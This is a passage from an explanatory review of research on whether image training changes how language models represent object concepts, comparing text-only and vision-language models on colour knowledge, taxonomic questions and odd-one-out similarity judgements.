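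More text should make up for people's silence about a fact more easily than for bias in what they mention. If people rarely mention that elephants are grey, a larger body of text will at least contain more of those mentions. But if three-quarters of the colours they mention are untypical, more text of the same sort will keep roughly the same proportion. To correct for that bias, a model has to learn from how people mention a colour. For example, "elephants are grey" describes the whole species, while "a white elephant" describes an exception.

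Larger language models seem to learn simple facts about appearance from text. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that some smaller models give "green" as the colour of a banana, apparently because writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones. GPT-4 correctly gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as text-only, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as a model trained on images, which weakens its answers as evidence about learning from text alone.

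Text also loses detail because size and colour vary continuously, while words divide them into a few broad classes. Kim and colleagues give the example of cherries and raspberries, which are both called "red" although their reds visibly differ. Text should therefore convey differences between broad groups better than differences within them. Blind people's knowledge fits this pattern. They agreed with sighted people that elephants are larger than cows, but only sighted people consistently judged bears to be larger than cows. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differed more when they compared one bird or mammal with another than when they compared places.

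Inference can supply some perceptual information that language doesn't state directly. Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 people blind from birth and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people's answers correlated with sighted people's at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. Blind people often referred to what the object was for when explaining their answers. One said that a fairy tale book is for children and that colours attract a child's attention.

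GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference in colourfulness within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). With only 30 pairs, the gap may be partly due to chance. But we would expect such a gap if GPT-4 and blind people worked out the answer from an object's purpose, while sighted people also remembered what such objects look like.

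### How text training prepares a model to see

Text also affects what a model can later learn from images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on different selections of text, connected each one to a network already trained on images, and then trained the combination on pictures with captions and questions. They kept the later steps the same to measure how much the text contributed. They tested the finished models on questions about pictures from 16 benchmarks.

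More text and more parameters generally led to better scores, but the kind of text also mattered. Increasing the share of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning improved the results until that share reached about 75% of the training text. A small amount of text about how things look, such as their colours, shapes and positions, helped, but adding more did not. The best mixture, with about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, had an average score of 32.7%. Reducing the visual share to 5% gave 31.9%, and raising it to 30% gave 31.6%. These differences are small, and Han and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so the results are weak evidence for the exact proportions.

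They found a clearer division between reasoning about a picture and perceiving what is in it. Training on reasoning text raised scores on the more reasoning-heavy tests in much the same way with three different image networks. Perception depended more on the image network and on the later training with pictures. When they removed the training examples aimed at perception, scores fell most on general questions about pictures and on reading text and charts.

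The results make it harder to separate the effects of image training and scale, because a larger text-only model is also a better starting point for image training. Some of what a vision-language model appears to have gained from pictures may come from the text it learned from first. However, the results come from models that attach a separate image network to a finished language model, and they measure how well those models answer questions about pictures, which is not the same as having human-like concepts.

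## How image training reaches a model's word representations

When a language model processes the word "lemon", it looks up a fixed list of numbers for it, called an embedding. A stack of layers then transforms that list and mixes in information from the rest of the prompt, producing the activations that researchers measure. To choose the next word, the model compares its final activation with a second set of stored lists, called the unembedding, which has one list for each word the model could produce. Training sets the weights, which are the stored numbers in the embedding, the layers and the unembedding.

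Image training can therefore change how a model represents "lemon" in a written prompt only by altering the weights that process text or by adding parts that still operate when there is no image. In one common design, image training does neither.

### Paired encoders

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two encoders, networks that each turn an input into a single list of numbers. One encoder takes images and the other takes text. Training gives them a batch of photographs with captions and measures how similar each photograph's list is to each caption's. The probability of picking the right caption for photograph i is

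P(caption i | photograph i) = exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of photograph i to caption j, and the sum runs over all the captions in the batch. Suppose a photograph of a lemon scores 2 with "a lemon on a plate" and 1 with "a hammer on a bench". With only these two captions, the probability of the right one is 0.73. Training adjusts both encoders to raise it, and does the same for picking the right photograph for each caption. Researchers call this contrastive training, because each correct pair competes with the incorrect ones.

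The adjustments apply directly to the text encoder, so photographs shape its representation of "lemon" even when it later receives the word alone. But the encoder learns only what helps to match pictures with captions. A lemon's colour helps a great deal, but its sourness helps only if captions that mention it go with a recognisable kind of picture. Training can also discard visual detail that captions don't need. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that image encoders trained to match text do not preserve fine detail about where things are in a picture.

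CLIP's text encoder has no natural text-only counterpart, because its training task is to match text with images. An ordinary language model differs from it in training task and training text, as well as in the use of images. To get two models that differ only in image training, researchers need a design that starts from an already trained language model.

### An adapter on a frozen language model

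*Flamingo* (2022) describes a vision-language model from DeepMind that keeps the original language model's weights frozen, meaning that training never changes them. New blocks between the frozen layers let each word draw on the image. In simplified form, a block adds its result to a word's activation h like this:

new h = h + tanh(g) × (information from the image)

The gate g starts at zero, and tanh(0) is zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts the gates and the new blocks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that these blocks also contain ordinary dense layers. A dense layer could alter a word's activation even without an image, so freezing the language model guarantees unchanged text processing only if the software skips the new blocks when there is no image. Llama 3.2 Vision uses similar blocks, and its software skips them in that case.

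Another type of adapter converts an image into inputs that the language model processes like a series of words. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) did this for GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters. An image encoder converts each patch of the picture into a list of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts that list into the format of a word embedding. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, which has about 50 million parameters. Without an image, the projector is not used, so the model computes exactly what it did before. On MMMU-Pro, a test built around pictures, the model correctly answered 42.3% of the questions without the pictures and 56.8% with them.

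They also looked at how GLM-5.2 processes a photograph of a dog on grass, using a method that estimates how strongly each activation would push the model towards producing a given word. The patches showing the dog already favoured "dog" by layer 12 of 78. The average image activation and the average text activation pointed in almost unrelated directions at the input (a cosine similarity of 0.02) and in nearly the same direction by layer 77 (0.91). Since the language model's weights never changed, training had taught the projector to fit images into a concept space that came from text.

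Even when a model is frozen, its word representations can include information from an image in the prompt. This is another reason to use text-only prompts when testing what a model has learned.

### Joint training

Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models update the image encoder and the language model together. If such a model is given a picture of a lemon and fails to predict "yellow" in the caption, training adjusts the language model's weights as well as the image encoder's. The same weights later process "lemon" in a written question, so the images can have a lasting effect on how the model represents the word.

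The effect may still be weaker than it sounds. When the picture shows that the lemon is yellow, the model can predict "yellow" from the picture, so it has less need to store a link between "lemon" and "yellow". The model could also learn that lemons are yellow from the caption text alone, or get better at written questions because its image training included many questions and answers. Researchers could separate the effect of the pictures from that of the text by training a second copy of the language model on the same captions and questions without the pictures.

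Joint training can also damage what the model learned from text. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons and finds more evidence that image training hurts performance on text-only tasks than that it helps. One exception is FLAVA, which gained about 8 percentage points over its text-only base on a set of language tasks. Developers have cited the risk of damage as a reason to freeze the language model.

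### The concreteness study and the frozen weights

Roy and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.2 Vision, and their results seemed to show that image training clearly affects how models handle words. On written questions, the vision-language models outscored their text-only counterparts by 9.5 percentage points in the smaller pair and 6.7 in the larger. Roy and colleagues also scored each question's concreteness by averaging human ratings of its words. The advantage was largest on the most concrete questions, as one would expect if pictures had taught the models about visible things.

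However, Meta built these vision-language models by adding an image encoder and an adapter to a language model. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) announcement states that during adapter training it "intentionally did not update the language-model parameters", so that developers could replace Llama 3.1 models with the new ones without losing any ability with text. The added parameters are not used to answer text-only questions, so if the weights that process text are the same, each pair should give the same answers to the same text prompts.

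*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's earlier account of its method, reports that for instruction tuning the researchers replaced the language weights with those of the instruction-tuned text model and froze them again. The published scores are consistent with this. Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* model card gives text scores for both sizes of the instruction-tuned vision model on four tests, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and multilingual mathematics. All eight scores match those of the text-only models to the decimal. Meta either reran the tests and got identical results or reused the old scores because it regarded the models as equivalent on text.

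Roy and colleagues' appendix suggests the test may be unreliable. They put the questions to the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and told them to answer immediately with an option letter or number (or, for one set, yes or no). Base models often fail to follow such instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each set of questions and the approximate score from guessing.

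| Questions | Guessing | 8B text-only | 11B vision | 70B text-only | 90B vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 25 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 91.6 |
| BoolQ (reading, yes or no) | 50 | 76.2 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.4 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 78.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 20 | 61.5 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
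| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 54.0 | 74.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 64.4 | 71.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 |

The smaller text-only model scored 35.3% on PIQA. A model that knew nothing about the physical world would score about 50% by guessing, so this one probably often failed to answer in a form that the scoring accepted. PIQA makes up 8% of the questions but accounts for almost a third of the smaller pair's gap. Without it, the gap falls from 9.5 to 7.1 percentage points for the smaller pair and from 6.7 to 5.4 for the larger. Many of PIQA's questions are probably among the most concrete, since they are about handling physical objects. A formatting failure there could therefore also help explain why the advantage grew with concreteness.

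The text-only model's score on ARC-Challenge also looks too low. Meta measured 79.7% for the 8-billion-parameter base model, compared with 65.7% in the concreteness study. The prompts may have differed, but Meta's figure is about the same as the vision-language model's score in the study (78.4%).

The evidence from inside the models is also hard to attribute to image training. Roy and colleagues averaged each word's final-layer activations and used t-SNE to draw the words on a flat map. Highly concrete words were less spread out for the vision-language models than for the text-only ones, with dispersion scores of 0.66 versus 0.76 in the smaller pair and 0.77 versus 0.87 in the larger. But t-SNE mainly keeps close neighbours together and can badly distort larger distances. The dispersion score also depends on the angle between words as seen from the centre of the map, so moving a cluster outwards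 lowers its score even if its shape stays the same. The map can also differ between runs on identical activations.

Roy and colleagues also examined attention, the process by which a layer determines how much each word draws on the others. They correlated each word's concreteness with how widely its attention was spread. The correlations matched in the first layer but differed in the second, where they were −0.32 for the smaller text-only model and −0.28 for its vision-language partner. Meta's design places adapter blocks after every fourth ordinary layer, so the adapter cannot have caused the difference in the second layer. The models must have differed in their language weights, in the input they received or in how the software ran them.

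Roy and colleagues also asked the larger models to rate how concrete words are, this time using the instruction-tuned versions. The vision-language model's ratings diverged slightly less from human ones (9.4 against 10.1, where zero is a perfect match). But the prompt asked for ratings from 1 to 7, while the human ratings ran from 1 to 5, and the paper describes no conversion. A model that followed the instructions perfectly could therefore score worse than one that avoided the top of the scale.

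The study shows that two sets of released models behaved differently in one test setup. It can show that image training changed how the models represent words only if their language weights turn out to differ, which a direct comparison of the model files would reveal. If the weights are the same, the gaps of 9.5 and 6.7 points measure how much the setup alone can distort such a comparison. Either way, the earlier near tie between image training and scale is no longer good evidence about their relative value.

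### Taxonomic knowledge in matched pairs

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared seven matched pairs, most of which don't have Meta's design. They tested knowledge of categories, such as that a dog is a canine, a mammal and an animal. Their test, TaxonomiGQA, takes an existing set of questions about photographs and replaces each photograph with a written description of the scene. A description might mention a dog on a surfboard, and the question might ask whether there are any mammals. To get an item right, a model must correctly answer both that question and four versions of it about things that are not in the scene, such as fruits. Random yes-or-no guessing would succeed on about 3% of items.

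The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs, but LLaVA-1.5 did not outperform Vicuna, the text-only model it was built from. Qin and colleagues removed the scene descriptions to check whether the vision-language models had memorised the original questions. Accuracy on the plain yes-or-no questions fell to between 49% and 60%, close to guessing, so memorised answers explain little of the advantage.

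Qin and colleagues then tested whether image training had changed the models' knowledge of categories or only how they used it. When asked directly whether a cat is an animal, and whether it is a vehicle or a fruit, the two models in most pairs performed similarly and well. In a representational similarity analysis of the unembeddings, the two models in each pair correlated at 0.95 or more, and both resembled WordNet's hierarchy of word meanings to about the same degree (0.38 to 0.43). Image training didn't make the input embeddings any better at separating true category members from other things, and in one pair it made them slightly worse.

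These checks cover the stored lists at the two ends of the network more thoroughly than the layers between them. The direct questions involve the whole network, but they may have been too easy to reveal a small difference. The results make it unlikely that image training completely reorganised the models' categories, but smaller changes are still possible.

Qin and colleagues did find differences when a model processed a category in context. They studied Alibaba's text-only Qwen2.5 and its vision-language version, one of the pairs with the clearest gap. In the vision-language model, the similarity between "dog" in the description and "mammal" in the question usually better predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Its activations also separated questions about a true category from questions about a false one more cleanly. Qin and colleagues conclude that image training helps models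 use knowledge they already have about categories. Blind people who know the colours of fruits but don't sort by them show a similar gap between having knowledge and using it.

Pictures may be responsible for this improvement. Qin and colleagues used photographs from THINGS to measure how much the members of each category look alike. Equines, for example, look much more alike than animals in general do. The vision-language Qwen model did better on categories whose members looked more alike, with an estimated effect of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The effect for the text-only model was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which was not statistically reliable. Given these standard errors, the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

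Vision-language models may also do better because of practice. They typically train on many questions about what is in a scene, and TaxonomiGQA asks similar questions about scenes described in words. Removing the descriptions rules out memorised answers but not this kind of practice. Instruction tuning also complicates the comparison in one of the pairs with the clearest advantage, because Molmo had it and its text-only partner, the base version of Qwen2, did not.

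The two Llama pairs raise the same problem here as in the concreteness study. Qin and colleagues report an advantage for the vision-language model in both pairs, although Meta's account implies there should be none. They restricted every model to answering yes or no, so badly formatted answers cannot be the reason. Either Meta's released models differ in some undocumented way, or something in the setup favoured the vision-language versions. Until someone explains the Llama result, it is hard to know how much of the advantage in the other pairs comes from image training.

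### Image training with little text

All these models were trained on a great deal of text before any images. Images might help more when a model has less text, because its knowledge of words has more gaps. *Language with Vision* (2022) tested this by using GloVe to train static word vectors from scratch on two small collections of text, then adjusting the vectors with images. On both collections, the adjusted vectors matched human ratings of word similarity significantly better than the originals. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas likewise conclude in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) that images help models learn words when data are limited.

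The benefit depends on how the model uses the images, since most attempts to add images to small language models in the BabyLM work failed to beat the baselines. A static vector is also much simpler to adjust than a modern language model, because any change to the vector directly changes the word's representation.

If images help mainly when text is scarce, they could be important in explaining how children learn words but add little to a model trained on trillions of words, because more text would fill many of the same gaps. Images should keep an advantage longest for properties that writing leaves out or misrepresents, such as the exact red of a raspberry.

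### Which current models allow a comparison

Few of the largest models of 2026 offer a clean test of how image training changes a model's response to words alone. Text-only training does continue at very large scale. Lee and colleagues describe GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as having no built-in vision, and they added a projector to Nvidia's text-only Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. But they froze the language weights in the vision-language versions they made, so those versions can't be used to study the effect of images on those responses.

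They could still be useful as a control. A researcher could run the same written test on GLM-5.2 with and without its projector. Because the language weights are identical, any difference in the results would point to a fault in the setup, of the kind that may have affected the Llama comparisons.

Joint training offers more informative pairs, but the text-only models in the pairs that Qin and colleagues studied have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, about a hundredth of GLM-5.2's total. To make a matched pair at GLM-5.2's size, someone would have to continue training the language model itself on captioned images, and ideally train another copy on the captions alone.

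## Odd-one-out judgements and the object dimensions behind them

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that people had answered about the THINGS objects. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a text-only model, received each object's name and a short definition from WordNet, Google or Wikipedia. Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a vision-language model, received three photographs side by side, much as people had. Du and colleagues then ran SPoSE on each model's choices to recover the dimensions behind them. Both models date from 2023, so their exact scores matter less now than what we can and cannot learn about image training by comparing them.

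### How well the dimensions describe each model

Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human set, so the equal number is not a finding. SPoSE's predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions.

The dimensions correctly predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's choices on new triplets, 63.4% of Gemini's and 64.1% of people's. These figures measure how well each set of dimensions describes the system it came from, not how closely the models agree with people. The noise ceilings were 65.1% for GPT-3.5, 73.8% for Gemini and 67.2% for people, so the dimensions get about 74% of the way from guessing to the ceiling for both models and 91% of the way for people. A short list of fixed properties seems to describe people's choices better than either model's.

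The models' ceilings are oddly low. Du and colleagues set both models to answer with almost no randomness and repeated 1,000 questions at least 14 times each. The answers should have been nearly the same each time, yet even a perfect predictor would have missed about a third of GPT-3.5's. Perhaps the objects changed places between repeats and the models' answers changed with them. If so, some of the choices reflect the order of the objects rather than the model's concepts.

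### Which dimensions match

Du and colleagues counted a model's dimension as strongly matched if the objects' weights on it correlated above 0.4 with their weights on a human dimension. By this standard, 31 of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched. At a looser threshold of 0.2, all three systems shared 38 dimensions.

The vision-language model has 11 more matches, but the count is a rough measure. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variation. Several of a model's dimensions can also match the same human one. For example, the single human "fluid-related" dimension splits into "container" and "fluid-related" in Gemini. Gemini, with 42 matches, may therefore have reproduced fewer than 42 of the 66 human dimensions.

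The labels show more clearly how the three sets differ. For each of the models' dimensions, ten of the researchers looked at the objects with the highest weights and suggested labels, and the lead researchers chose the final ones. The human labels came from earlier work. The table below counts the labels by subject, and a label that mentions two subjects counts towards both.

| Subject of the label | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
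|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of food or drink | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Kinds of animal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| A named colour | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| A shape, such as round, flat or spiky | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Number, arrangement or pattern | 1 | 9 | 7 |

GPT-3.5 divides food into vegetables, fruit, nuts, condiments, frozen treats, hot drinks and other categories, while people mostly use the broader property "food-related". People know the difference between a nut and a vegetable, as Du and colleagues point out, but they seem to use the broader property when choosing among three unrelated objects.

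Neither GPT-3.5 nor Gemini has a dimension labelled "red" or "black", and the only colour among Gemini's labels is in "plant-related/green". Du and colleagues say that Gemini gained dimensions for shape and spatial layout that GPT-3.5 lacked. The labels support the claim about layout better than the one about shape. GPT-3.5 has as many shape dimensions as Gemini: "rodlike/elongated", "thin/flat", "spiny/spiky" and "sharp". Gemini differs in having layout dimensions such as "serried/stacked" and "dense/many small things".

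Labels are also open to interpretation. Du and colleagues asked a later Gemini model to name the same dimensions from pictures of their top objects. It called the "round/curvature" dimension "obsolete technology" and the "serried/stacked" dimension "round objects/circular shapes". The researchers plausibly attribute this to Gemini's weakness at finding a common theme, but old gadgets may well have been the common theme of the "round/curvature" pictures. If that dimension's top objects are both round and obsolete, it is weak evidence that a model organises objects by shape.

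### What a missing "red" means

A model without a "red" dimension may still contain information about which things are red. In one example, people chose by colour and GPT-3.5 did not, but it made the same choice as people when Du and colleagues added an instruction to focus on "red" or "color". GPT-3.5 evidently had the information but didn't use it unprompted, like the blind participants who could name the colours of fruits but didn't sort by them.

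Gemini's lack of a "red" dimension is more surprising, because it was shown the photographs. Colour was available both in training and during the test, but it still did not become an important basis for similarity. Later vision-language models clearly can use colour when little else distinguishes the objects. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* tested GPT-4o with such objects.

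The 2025 paper derives dimensions from GPT-4o's similarity ratings of 360 photographs of rocks and rotates them to fit the human dimensions. It reports correlations between the two sets of 0.93 for lightness and 0.80 for hue from red to green. Rocks differ mainly in how they look, whereas a THINGS triplet, such as two foods and a vehicle, usually offers an easier basis for choosing the odd one out.

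People also draw on more properties at once than the models do. Du and colleagues removed each object's weakest dimensions until the predictions got worse. Keeping 95 to 99% of the predictive performance required 7 to 13 dimensions per object for humans, compared with 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini. The researchers attribute GPT-3.5's lower number to its lack of visual input, but Gemini had visual input and needed only slightly more.

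More visual information doesn't automatically make a system more human-like either. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) applies a similar analysis to image-trained networks and finds that they rely mostly on visual dimensions, while people rely mostly on semantic ones, which describe what a thing is or what it is for. Du and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Gemini had more semantic dimensions and fewer visual ones than people. Human judgements seem to fall between those of the two kinds of system.

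### Where the text-only model did better

Du and colleagues also tested how well the dimensions separate 18 everyday categories, such as tools, clothing and food. For each of 1,112 objects, they averaged the weights of the other objects in each category, then checked whether the object was closest to the average for its own category. The dimensions from GPT-3.5, the text-only model, put 83.4% of objects in the right category, which was closer to the 87.1% for people's dimensions than Gemini's 78.3% was. Guessing would score about 10%.

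The definitions probably helped, because a definition often states the category outright. For example, E and colleagues' later study described a strawberry as "sweet fleshy red fruit". Gemini had to identify the object from a photograph before it could use the category. GPT-3.5's many narrow dimensions for food and animals are less like the human dimensions, but they would also make those categories easier to separate.

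A model can have a high category score without being fully human-like. A system that sorted every object perfectly by category would score 100%, but it would miss cases where people pair objects from different categories, such as a lipstick and a tomato because both are red. The result does show that a model can learn the broad organisation of everyday objects without images, and that image training gave Gemini no visible advantage on this measure.

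### A comparison at similar size

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision come from different companies, which trained them on different data and haven't published their sizes. Du and colleagues ran a smaller test with two open models of similar size, Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL (7 billion). The models judged every possible triplet of 48 objects. The similarity of two objects was the proportion of triplets in which the model treated them as the most similar pair.

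Llama's similarity table correlated with the human one at 0.51, and Qwen2-VL's at 0.70. The number of parameters can't explain this large difference. But the models also differ in maker, training text and instruction tuning, and Llama again received names and definitions while Qwen2-VL received photographs. A closer comparison would use the text-only model that Alibaba built Qwen2-VL from.

The order reversed when Du and colleagues compared activations. Llama's activations for the definitions matched human similarities at 0.49, and Qwen2-VL's for the photographs at 0.42. But the Qwen2-VL activations came from its image encoder, before the language model had processed anything, so the lower score is weak evidence about the concepts of the model as a whole.

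### Pictures in training and pictures in the test

The main problem with both comparisons is that the vision-language models had photographs during the test as well as in training, so their advantage may come from either. Some of Gemini's extra dimensions seem to come from the test photographs. For example, "dense/many small things" describes a photograph of a heap of almonds better than an almond. People have similar dimensions, such as "coarse pattern/many things", probably because they saw the same kind of photograph. Agreement on these dimensions shows that Gemini and people noticed the same features of the pictures, but doesn't establish that they have similar concepts.

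People's judgements also depend on whether they see images or text. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025), one group arranged 100 photographs of natural scenes by similarity, and another arranged sentences describing the same scenes. The two groups' average similarity tables correlated at 0.78. Some of the gap between 0.78 and 1 must be noise, but an object's name alone would leave out much more than these sentences, which described the particular photographs. A sighted person given only names might therefore also score below Gemini on a standard built from photographs.

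The fairest standard for GPT-3.5 would be people's choices between words. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports over 1.3 million such judgements, collected to compare the dimensions behind them with 49 dimensions from photographs. The other solution is to give every model the same input, as Studdiford and colleagues did with words for all 77 of their models.

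Du and colleagues acknowledged the problem and tested part of it. They had another vision-language model, LLaVA, write a detailed description of each photograph, then gave these to Llama 3.1 in place of the general definitions. The match between Llama's activations and human similarities rose from 0.49 to 0.53. SPoSE also recovered dimensions for colour, texture and spatial layout that had not appeared with the definitions. Llama's training had not changed, so the change of input alone produced a colour dimension in a text-only model.

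The table sets out the results for the 48 objects by what each model received.

| Model | Names and definitions | Photographs, or descriptions of them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (text-only), choices | 0.51 | no result |
| Llama 3.1 (text-only), activations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-VL (vision-language), choices | no result | 0.70 |
| Qwen2-VL (vision-language), image encoder | not applicable | 0.42 |

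The gain of 0.04 can't be compared directly with the gap of 0.19 between the two models' choices, because the gain comes from activations. It therefore doesn't show that the pictures in the test explain only about a fifth of the gap and that training explains the rest. LLaVA's descriptions also leave out much of what the photographs show, and may emphasize things that people ignored. Both empty cells still need results. If Qwen2-VL still scored near 0.70 with only names and definitions, that would be good evidence that its training had given it more human-like concepts. If its score fell to about 0.5, the pictures in the test would be the more likely explanation.

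### The brain comparison

Du and colleagues also compared the dimensions with brain scans of four people looking at photographs of natural scenes. For each small region of the brain, they correlated how similar the photographs were in the activity they produced with how similar they were on each set of dimensions. GPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the dimensions from human choices, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When the researchers used the dimensions to predict the activity at each point in the brain, GPT-3.5's did about 90% as well as the human dimensions, and Gemini's did nearly as well as them.

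These photographs were not from THINGS, so none of the three sets of dimensions covered them. The researchers therefore trained a regression to estimate each photograph's weights from CLIP's representation of it. Even the "text-only" score thus depends on a model trained on images, which may have made GPT-3.5's dimensions look more brain-like. The scans also recorded people looking at pictures, so they share the choices' bias towards visual detail.

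### Tuning a model on human dimensions

Models trained on images still differ considerably from humans in their judgements, and E and colleagues tried to close this gap. For each triplet, they identified the human dimension that mattered most to the choice and had a language model write an explanation comparing the objects on that dimension. They then tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models to produce the explanation followed by the human choice, using 80,000 triplets mixed with about 229,000 general examples. They call the tuned models CogAlign.

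The table shows how often each model agreed with the human choice on 453,642 triplets that were not in the tuning data. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 68.7%.

| Size of Qwen3-VL | Answering directly | Reasoning first | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8 billion | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30 billion | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

Letting the models reason before answering raised their scores by 12 to 18 percentage points, while tuning added another 1 to 5. The format of the test therefore made a much larger difference than tuning or size. The three models' sizes are also not directly comparable, because the largest is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one word.

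Even the tuned models closed only about two-thirds of the gap between chance and the ceiling. E and colleagues suggest that teaching one dimension per choice limits what the models can learn, because people often weigh several. They also used only about 2% of the available triplets. SPoSE's predictions of human choices are about 64% accurate, so the human dimensions contain more than the models learned.

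Describing the human dimensions in the prompt worked less well than tuning the model. When the prompt named the deciding dimension for each triplet, the smallest model's score fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. When the prompt gave it all 66 dimensions to choose from, it scored 52.7%. In many of these failures, the model repeatedly listed irrelevant properties until it ran out of space, so the drop reflects poor control over its answers at least as much as a lack of human-like concepts.

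The researchers ran two controls to check that the dimensions were responsible for the improvement. Tuning the smallest model on general step-by-step explanations lowered its score to 47.6%. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model, scored 56.6% before tuning, 56.2% after tuning on human choices without explanations, and 59.3% after the full method. These results support the conclusion that the dimensions mattered, although the researchers report each control for only one model. The tuning and test triplets also draw on the same 1,854 objects, so the models may have learned which properties people tend to use for particular objects rather than a general way of judging similarity.

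The explanations are an unreliable record of why people chose as they did. In one training example, people had left out a corset and kept bacon and a piggy bank. The explanation compared all three as food, and linked the piggy bank to food because its savings might buy some. It seems much more likely that people were thinking of pigs. Another AI model graded a sample of the explanations and judged about 70% to be logically valid and only 55% to be free of forced connections.

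E and colleagues also report that tuning made the smallest model's activations more similar to brain activity in people looking at pictures. Their brain maps don't show where the match got worse, because they set every decrease to almost zero before drawing the maps. They say the decreases were tiny.

### The text-based comparison

For comparison, E and colleagues tested Centaur, a text-based model with 70 billion parameters. It agreed with people 52.0% of the time, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL after reasoning. Centaur is not an ordinary text-only model, so these similar scores don't by themselves show that images make up for a model being almost nine times smaller.

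Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by tuning Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. These included 2.6 million odd-one-out choices from THINGS, with the objects given only by name. Centaur was therefore trained on far more human answers to this task than the CogAlign models were, and its training data may have included some of the triplets in the CogAlign test. However, people made the THINGS choices by looking at photographs, which Centaur never received.

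The tuning greatly improved the model's predictions of people's choices. Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the choices people made, so lower is better. Giving each of the three objects an equal chance would score ln 3, or 1.10. The original Llama scored 1.14, slightly worse than chance, and Centaur scored 0.81. A simple model with 16 dimensions per object, fitted to the human choices, scored 0.83.

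Llama may still have had information about how similar the objects were. The text-only LLaMA3-70B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 52.4% on THINGS choices when researchers gave it definitions and read its activations. It matched Centaur's score without being tuned on human choices. It also matched the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which was trained on images and given the photographs. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but they give no sign that a vision-language model must do better on this task than a large text-only one.

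For 48 objects, the similarity table built from Centaur's choices correlated with the human table at 0.65, compared with 0.73 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.82 for the smallest Qwen3-VL, both before tuning. The smallest Qwen3-VL had a more human-like table than Qwen2.5-VL even though it matched fewer individual human choices (53.4% against 56.6%). This can happen because a similarity table averages over many triplets, so inconsistent answers partly cancel out.

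Qwen2-VL had scored 0.70 in the earlier study, apparently on the same 48 objects. The match with people therefore rose from 0.70 to 0.73 to 0.82 across three generations of Alibaba's vision-language models. The prompts differed between the studies, which may account for some of the rise. Neither image training nor the number of parameters can explain the improvement, because all three models were trained on images and the newest, which did best, has only 4 billion parameters while the others have 7 billion.

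## Separating model size from image training across many models

When two models differ in size, tuning and image training, comparing their scores can't show which difference mattered. With enough models, researchers can estimate each factor's contribution statistically. Studdiford and colleagues did this with 77 open models, ranging from 100 million to 42 billion parameters, and found that instruction tuning mattered most and that image training did not help.

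The researchers picked 128 THINGS objects, such as "lion", "banjo" and "taxi", that vary in size, familiarity and whether they are alive or artificial. Each model was given the objects only as words and answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third. The researchers used ordinal embedding to turn each model's answers into a concept space, then compared it with the space built from people's choices between photographs. The match, measured by Procrustes R² (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J-6B, an untuned model from 2021, to 0.492 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters.

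### Each factor alone and all factors together

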